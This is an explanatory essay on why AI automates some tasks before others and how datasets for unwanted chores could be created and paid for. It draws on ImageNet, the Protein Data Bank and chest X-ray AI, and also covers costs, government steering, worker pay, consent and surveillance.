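Illustration is the best evidence that data matters more than easy checking. AI learned to make pictures early, although they are hard to score automatically, and billions of them are available online. Mathematical proof is the best evidence that easy checking matters more, because AI learned to produce formal proofs despite a shortage of formal examples. It is also evidence against explaining the order by profit, at least profit from saved wages. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so AI companies must have had other reasons to work on them, such as demonstrating what their models can do.

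Comparing driving with laundry rules out the harm mistakes cause as the main explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between data and evolution. Both tasks depend on eyesight, which is ancient, but laundry also depends on the hands and has far fewer recordings, so either difference could explain the order. The experiments that gave robots more human video are more informative because they changed the amount of data and kept the chore the same.

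The explanations lead to the most different near-term predictions for data entry. There are few public records of how people do this work, but its results are often easy to check, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how easily AI could practise each job ranks data entry keyers first. AI agents have already improved quickly at related work, such as Zapier's simulated business processes. If companies hand over most data entry within a few years without first recording large numbers of clerks at work, easy checking will be a large part of the reason. If agents improve only where companies have made such recordings, that will be much stronger evidence for the data explanation than programming is.

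## Can data be created on purpose for the tasks people want to give up?

People can create data on purpose for the tasks they want to give up, and the cost is probably affordable even for household chores. The scientific datasets ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank helped machines become far better at the tasks those datasets covered, though the machines also needed better algorithms. People can go on doing a task for years after the data exists, as they have with reading chest X-rays. Choosing the right tasks and treating fairly the people who do or record them are harder than creating the data.

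### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006. Most researchers were then trying to improve their algorithms, but Li thought the algorithms had been trained on too few examples of how varied the world looks. She chose the task with little encouragement, and every federal grant application for the project failed.

The categories came from WordNet, a map of English vocabulary that the Princeton psychologist George Miller had begun in 1985. The team hoped to find about a thousand photographs for each kind of object, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. The web already had plenty of pictures, but someone had to check what was in them. Slides by the ImageNet team estimate how long this would take one person. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures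 for each, three checks per picture and two checks per second, the total is

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years without a break.

Li's team found enough checkers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Each saw a definition and a set of pictures and picked the ones that matched. An audit found that 99.7% of the labels were right, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

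ImageNet's labels were probably cheap. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which repeated the labeling, puts the work at 1.13 seconds per image. The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million photographs. If workers looked at ten candidates for each photograph they kept, and three people checked each candidate, the job took about 30,000 hours, which would cost about $450,000 at $15 an hour. This leaves out the time of ImageNet's own researchers, who spent two and a half years on the first version.

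Machines improved quickly once the data existed. Li's team published ImageNet in 2009 and began an annual contest in 2010. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won with a neural network that beat its nearest rival by almost 11 percentage points. By 2017 the winning accuracy had risen from 72% to 97%, better than people on the same test. Neural networks were already decades old, but they had lacked both large datasets and the graphics chips that made training fast enough.

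ImageNet shows that people can speed up the automation of a task by making data for it, but it isn't an example of doing so to relieve people of work they dislike, since few people spent much of their time naming objects in photographs. Li later worked on BEHAVIOR-1K, a project closer to that aim, in which researchers asked people what they wanted robots to do and used the answers to choose which household activities to simulate.

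### The Protein Data Bank

Proteins are long chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Biologists used to need years of laboratory work to find a single shape. Since 1971 they have stored their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. They worked out the shapes for their own research, not to train AI.

At first, scientists could keep their results to themselves. In the 1980s a group of them petitioned for a rule that anyone publishing a paper about a structure must also deposit the structure in the archive. Guidelines followed in 1989, and most journals eventually adopted the rule. The archive grew from 10,000 structures in 1999 to more than 230,000 today.

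Replacing the Protein Data Bank archive would cost more than $20 billion, according to *Impact*, a page by the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB. The estimate assumes $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. But nearly all of that money paid for research that laboratories would have done anyway. Checking a new structure and adding it to the archive cost about $420 in 2023, or 0.4% of the cost of finding it. Deliberately turning the research into a dataset was therefore cheap. It required setting a common format, persuading journals to require deposits and paying staff to check them.

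Researchers again had a fair test in CASP, a contest where teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. *Protein Data Bank*, a review of the archive's holdings and uses, explains that the archive and the laboratories keep the answers private until the contest closes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 won in 2020, and its predictions were often as accurate as less detailed laboratory results.

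That was 49 years after the archive opened, so the data existed long before anyone could make full use of it. AlphaFold also learned from public databases of protein sequences, which list the amino acids in each chain but not its shape. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* points out that AlphaFold's weakest predictions are often for proteins with few known relatives and for highly variable ones such as antibodies, because it has less data to learn from. Laboratories have continued their experiments, and they deposited a record 17,063 structures in 2023.

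### The X-rays that did not replace radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now". A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa). Yet that year American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places for diagnostic radiologists. Average pay was $520,000 according to Mousa and $571,000 according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026.

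Part of the problem was the data. Developers usually left out blurred scans and uncertain diagnoses, so the models learned mainly from easy cases. Their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans were not in the training data, and one model mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also answered only one question about one kind of scan. Better and more varied data could fix much of this, and models have improved since Mousa wrote.

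More data would not remove the other obstacles. Regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took 36% of radiologists' time, although the share is probably higher for those who now work remotely.

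Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Over the same period of digitisation, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

| | ImageNet | Protein Data Bank | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | A computer scientist | Biologists, for their own research | Medical AI researchers |
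| Cost of the data | Perhaps $450,000 for labels | Over $20 billion, mostly for research already under way | Hospitals had already paid for the scans |
| Time to a breakthrough | 3 years | 49 years | Beat a panel on one test in 2017; people still do the job |
| What else it took | Neural networks, fast chips | Sequence databases, better algorithms | Reliability across hospitals, approval, insurance |

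Automating household laundry should avoid most of the obstacles that slowed automation in radiology, because nobody needs a licence or malpractice insurance to fold their own shirts. Payroll and tax are more like radiology, since someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

### What the missing footage would cost

Ken Goldberg's estimate of the gap between robot data and the data behind language models gives a starting point for costing chores. Goldberg put the gap at 100,000 years, and a year has 8,760 hours, so closing it would take

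100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million hours.

If people earned $20 an hour for filming, their pay would come to about $17.5 billion. The filming would take 438,000 people a year of full-time work.

This is only one point in a very wide range:

| Assumption | Hours of filming | Pay at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| As much video as Dyna Robotics used | 1 million | $20 million |
| Memories.ai's target for March 2027 | 10 million | $200 million |
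| Goldberg's gap | 876 million | $17.5 billion |
| Goldberg's gap, with a tenth of the footage usable | 8.8 billion | $175 billion |
| Dyna's trend, extended to a perfect score | 19 billion | $375 billion |

The amount of data needed could be far smaller, partly because reading time is a poor measure of movement and robots start with models already trained on web data. Automating only laundry also wouldn't require footage of all manual work. Pay could be lower too. At the $2.60 an hour reported from India, 876 million hours would cost about $2.3 billion.

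It could also be far larger, especially if developers again had to discard nine tenths of the footage. If Dyna's trend continued, 876 million hours would raise its average score from 53% to about 85%, which is still too unreliable for handling wine glasses. Extending the trend that far is speculative, and ordinary video may not teach a robot how hard to grip, however much of it there is. Gloves or robots that record force would cost more per hour than a camera. The figures also leave out the cost of equipment, storage and checking.

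Even so, data would be a small part of the cost of automating housework. The $17.5 billion comes to about $135 for each of the roughly 130 million American households, while the best-known household robot costs $20,000. The robot would still cost far more than the data if the estimate were ten times too low.

Recording office work could be cheaper still. For about 107 of WORKBank's 844 tasks, workers wanted automation but experts thought AI couldn't yet do the work. If each task needed 1,000 hours of screen recordings at $50 an hour, recording them all would cost about $5 million. That figure is a guess, and screen recordings would miss much of what a clerk needs to know, but the main obstacle is getting employers and staff to agree to the recording.

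### Ways to pay for data

The most direct method is a public dataset. A government or charity pays people to record a task and lets any developer use the results, so firms don't each have to collect the same data. The sponsor has to decide what to record, though, and can get it wrong, for example by paying for a million hours of video when robots turn out to need measurements of grip.

A public dataset can also consist of practice cases. A tax authority, for example, could publish records for a million invented taxpayers, each with receipts, payslips and a correct return. Developers could train models on them without seeing anyone's real finances, and a program could check every return a model produces against the correct one. The tax authority is well placed to do this because it knows which mistakes people make. Of the tasks that Joanna Maciejewska said people hate, taxes may be the cheapest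 to help with.

Prizes pay for a result and leave competitors to decide how to get it. The organisers of a laundry contest could take robots to unfamiliar homes and give each robot a mixed load to wash, dry and fold. They wouldn't need to know whether the main obstacle was a lack of data or poor robot hands. ImageNet and CASP suggest that a trusted test attracts good teams. But a prize pays out only at the end, so it does little for a team that can't afford the data. Competitors may also build machines that do well only in the contest.

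A purchase commitment offers a larger reward. Suppose a government promised to buy 50,000 robots at $20,000 each for people whose disabilities make housework difficult, once a robot could do the laundry in unfamiliar homes with 95% reliability. The government would pay $1 billion if a company succeeded and almost nothing if none did. A company could then raise money to collect the data, knowing it would have a customer. The main difficulty is writing the standard, because a robot could meet a loosely written one and still be useless in a small flat.

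Governments could also subsidise recordings of any task that has few of them. The planner in the model by Farboodi and colleagues would do this when other tasks can't easily replace the one with few recordings. That planner doesn't consider which tasks people dislike, so subsidies should also depend on which tasks people say they want to give up.

Surveys can help choose broad kinds of work, such as cleaning or record-keeping, but they are much less reliable for single tasks. A sponsor would also need to ask whether data is what holds the task back, and who earns a living from it. For five familiar tasks, the answers might be:

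| Task | Do people want to give it up? | Is data a main obstacle? | Who could lose income? | Suitable support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing your own laundry | Mostly | Yes, along with touch | Laundry services | Shared recordings, a purchase commitment |
| Filing your own tax return | Probably | Partly | Tax preparers | Public practice cases |
| Scheduling appointments | Tax preparers do | Partly | Some office staff | Public practice cases |
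| Cleaning other people's homes | Householders do; cleaners may not | Yes | Cleaners | Only with protection for cleaners |
| Illustration | Mostly not | No | Illustrators | None |

### Should governments steer technology?

Economists say a government is "steering" technology when it tries to influence which inventions firms pursue, instead of only taxing and sharing out the gains afterward. One argument for steering is that profit is a poor guide to what is worth automating, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence of "inefficient targeting" suggests. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, notes that Acemoglu and Restrepo also emphasise technology's ability to create new tasks for people. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. A firm adding up the wages a machine would save has little reason to value work that doesn't exist yet.

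In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz assess which innovations are good for workers, using a model that accounts for whether an innovation makes labour more valuable, how much the affected workers earn compared with other people, and how much of the product's cost goes to labour. In a 2021 draft, they give intelligent assistants as an example of technology that helps workers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts such assistants with self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs while offering the drivers little in return.

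Korinek and Stiglitz's standard doesn't always favour automating the tasks people dislike. A cleaning robot would please householders, but it would do badly by this standard because it would replace cleaners, who are among the worst-paid workers in the economy. A tool that helped cleaners run their own businesses would do better, even though it wouldn't reduce the amount of cleaning people have to do.

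Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering is worth more where the social safety net is weak. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink, and redistributing income becomes the better option. Steering should then aim more at people's well-being and less at their productivity at work. If their model is right, the case for automating unpleasant chores becomes stronger as paid work becomes less important.

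Korinek's slides *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) list several ways to steer it: government research, taxes and subsidies on innovation, persuading entrepreneurs, and giving unions and works councils (bodies that represent a firm's employees) a say in decisions. Works councils seem especially useful for choosing which data to create, because workers know which parts of their jobs they would be glad to lose, and a council can bargain over what happens to the workers afterward.

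The best argument against steering is that officials choose badly. In 1998, American regulators approved software to help radiologists read mammograms, and from 2001 the public insurer Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each scan they read with it. The subsidy spread the technology quickly, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare did not stop the extra payment until 2018, according to Mousa.

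Officials can also make the mistake of rejecting a good proposal, as the reviewers who turned down ImageNet did with one of the most useful datasets in AI. The Protein Data Bank avoided this problem because nobody had to predict AlphaFold to see that a tidy public archive would be useful. These cases are a reason to favour broad datasets over ones designed around a single product, and to have payments end automatically unless the results are good.

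Critics can also object that firms already pay for chore data, as Komando, Hadid and Zhou report. A government that bought more of the same video would mostly be paying for what companies would have bought anyway. Private firms can change what they collect faster than most public programmes.

On present evidence, this objection is right about ordinary video of chores. Public money would do more where private firms have little reason to create data or share it. For instance, they may not find it worthwhile to build practice cases for small offices, and a firm that has paid for expensive recordings of touch will probably not share them with competitors.

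### Would the data speed up the wrong tasks too?

Data about a task people want to give up may also help machines do tasks people want to keep. ImageNet gives good reason to expect this, because developers soon found that a network trained on it learned other visual tasks more easily. Similarly, a robot that has learned to wash delicate glasses may be better at pottery.

The effect depends on how much data each task already has. Suppose laundry and pottery each have 10 hours of recordings, writing has the equivalent of a million, and a machine's ability grows with the square root of its data. If someone then records 1,000 hours of laundry, a tenth of which is also useful for pottery and writing, the machine becomes about 10 times as good at laundry and 3.3 times as good at pottery, but its writing hardly changes. Chore data is therefore little threat to writers and illustrators, whose work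 AI has already learned, but it could speed up the automation of cooking, gardening and crafts.

The objection is mainly about jobs, because people who do these things for pleasure don't have to stop when a machine learns to do them. Someone who enjoys cooking at home can keep cooking and leave the washing up to the robot. A professional cook or potter has less choice, because customers may prefer a cheaper machine-made product.

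### People who earn a living from the tasks

Automation affects workers differently depending on which parts of their job it takes over. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that looked much alike 40 years ago. Software took over the simpler work of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them the difficult cases. The clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder work, such as tracking stock and working out prices. Their wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%, because many more people could now do the job.

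Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. This matters for data creation because office workers most want to hand off routine record-keeping. If that is also the simplest part of their job, automating it may leave fewer jobs, with better work and better pay for those who stay, as happened with the accounting clerks. We can't learn from a survey of current workers which of them will stay.

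Wage insurance could soften the loss. An American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, within limits. Someone whose pay fell from $36,000 to $28,000 a year would get $4,000 a year for up to two years. Eligible workers found work about three months sooner than similar workers who were not eligible, and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

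This evidence is encouraging, but the insurance pays only people who find another job. It would also miss cleaners who work informally, because they have no recorded wage to insure. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that their proposals do nothing for most of the world's workers. A woman in India who films her housework may be helping to train a robot that replaces paid cleaners in her own city, and an American insurance scheme won't help those cleaners.

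A sponsor could reduce the harm by starting with tasks that few people do for pay. Laundry at home is a better first choice than hotel cleaning, though a robot that can do one will soon be useful for the other. The people who benefit from automated chores would need to share some of the gains with the people who used to do them for a living.

### Recording without surveillance

Employers can also use recordings of work to monitor workers, as Meta's staff feared when the company began logging their clicks and keystrokes. The pressure to record work is likely to grow. Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI expects the "entire economy" to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems learning from recordings of how professionals use their devices. An employer that collects such recordings to train AI could use them to decide whom to dismiss.

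The danger is greater when recording office work than housework. Someone filming the washing up can turn the camera off when they finish. A clerk's most useful decisions to record are those about unusual cases, and nobody knows when the next one will come, so an employer has to record all day to catch them. Filming at home may also capture relatives and visitors who haven't agreed to it.

Some methods collect less data. Paid volunteers can work through realistic cases in a mock office with invented customers. When the data has to come from a real workplace, staff could save a recording after an unusual case, with a short note explaining why they handled it that way. That note might be more useful to a developer than a week of recorded keystrokes. An outside body could hold the recordings so that managers never see them. These methods would cost more and miss some details, but workers who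 trust the programme should also provide more honest recordings.

### Consent, pay and ownership

Consent means little if someone could lose their job for refusing. Workers can choose more freely if they can refuse without giving a reason, know which tasks the recordings will help automate, and can change their minds later. A company can delete a video if someone withdraws, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so people need to know before filming that part of their decision is permanent.

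ImageNet's team paid the people who labelled photographs, but the people who took them generally got nothing. Scientists who deposit a protein structure in the Protein Data Bank aren't paid either, but they can use everyone else's structures for free, and other researchers cite their work. People who film chores get a wage but usually no lasting share in the result.

A royalty could give them one, but its value depends on how many people share it. Suppose a company sells a million robots and pays $100 from each sale, or $100 million in total, to the people who supplied the footage. Split over a million hours of video, that adds $100 an hour, which would transform the income of someone earning $2.60 an hour, but split over 876 million hours it adds only 11 cents an hour.

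Contributors could also keep ownership and sell the same recording several times, the arrangement that Jones and Tonetti favour for consumers' data. A person filming alone has little power to insist on this, because a company can easily find someone else who washes dishes. A cooperative representing thousands of people could set a minimum price and refuse exclusive contracts.

Autor and Thompson suggest a broader solution, universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. People would then gain from automation whether or not they had supplied data. This is fairer to a cleaner who never owned a camera but still loses work to a robot. But even if the policy started immediately, it would take decades to spread ownership widely.

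### Can people slow automation by withholding data?

Writers and illustrators can do little to slow automation by withholding their work now, because developers already have so much of it. Under the corrected formula for language-model training, losing half the training text for a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla would raise the part of the error that comes from limited data by about 29% (a factor of 2^0.366), but the total error by only about 1%. Half the world's writers would have to withdraw everything they had ever published to cause that loss, and developers could make up for some of it with a larger model. Writers can still have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to be paid or to keep a machine from copying their style.

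Withholding data has more effect where recordings are scarce, but only if the people who could supply them act together. Before journals required laboratories to share the protein shapes they had worked out, a laboratory could keep them to itself, and if most had done so, AlphaFold would have had far less to learn from. But each laboratory gained more from publishing a paper than from keeping a shape secret, so it had a reason to share once journals made that a condition of publication.

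People who do housework have almost no chance of blocking data collection by refusing to be filmed. Nearly everyone knows how to wash a plate, so if people in one country refused, the filming companies would go to another. Specialised office staff are in a stronger position. Only a few people may know how a particular insurer settles its disputed claims, and if they all decline to explain their decisions, the insurer can't easily buy that knowledge elsewhere. But the employer usually owns the emails and files they have already produced, and an AI agent may learn some of the work through practice instead.

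Refusing to record the exceptions is therefore most useful as a bargaining position. Staff may get something lasting if they agree to record them in return for job guarantees or a share of the savings. An outright refusal may only delay the change, and staff would keep the dull parts of the job for longer, including the ones they said in surveys they wanted to lose.
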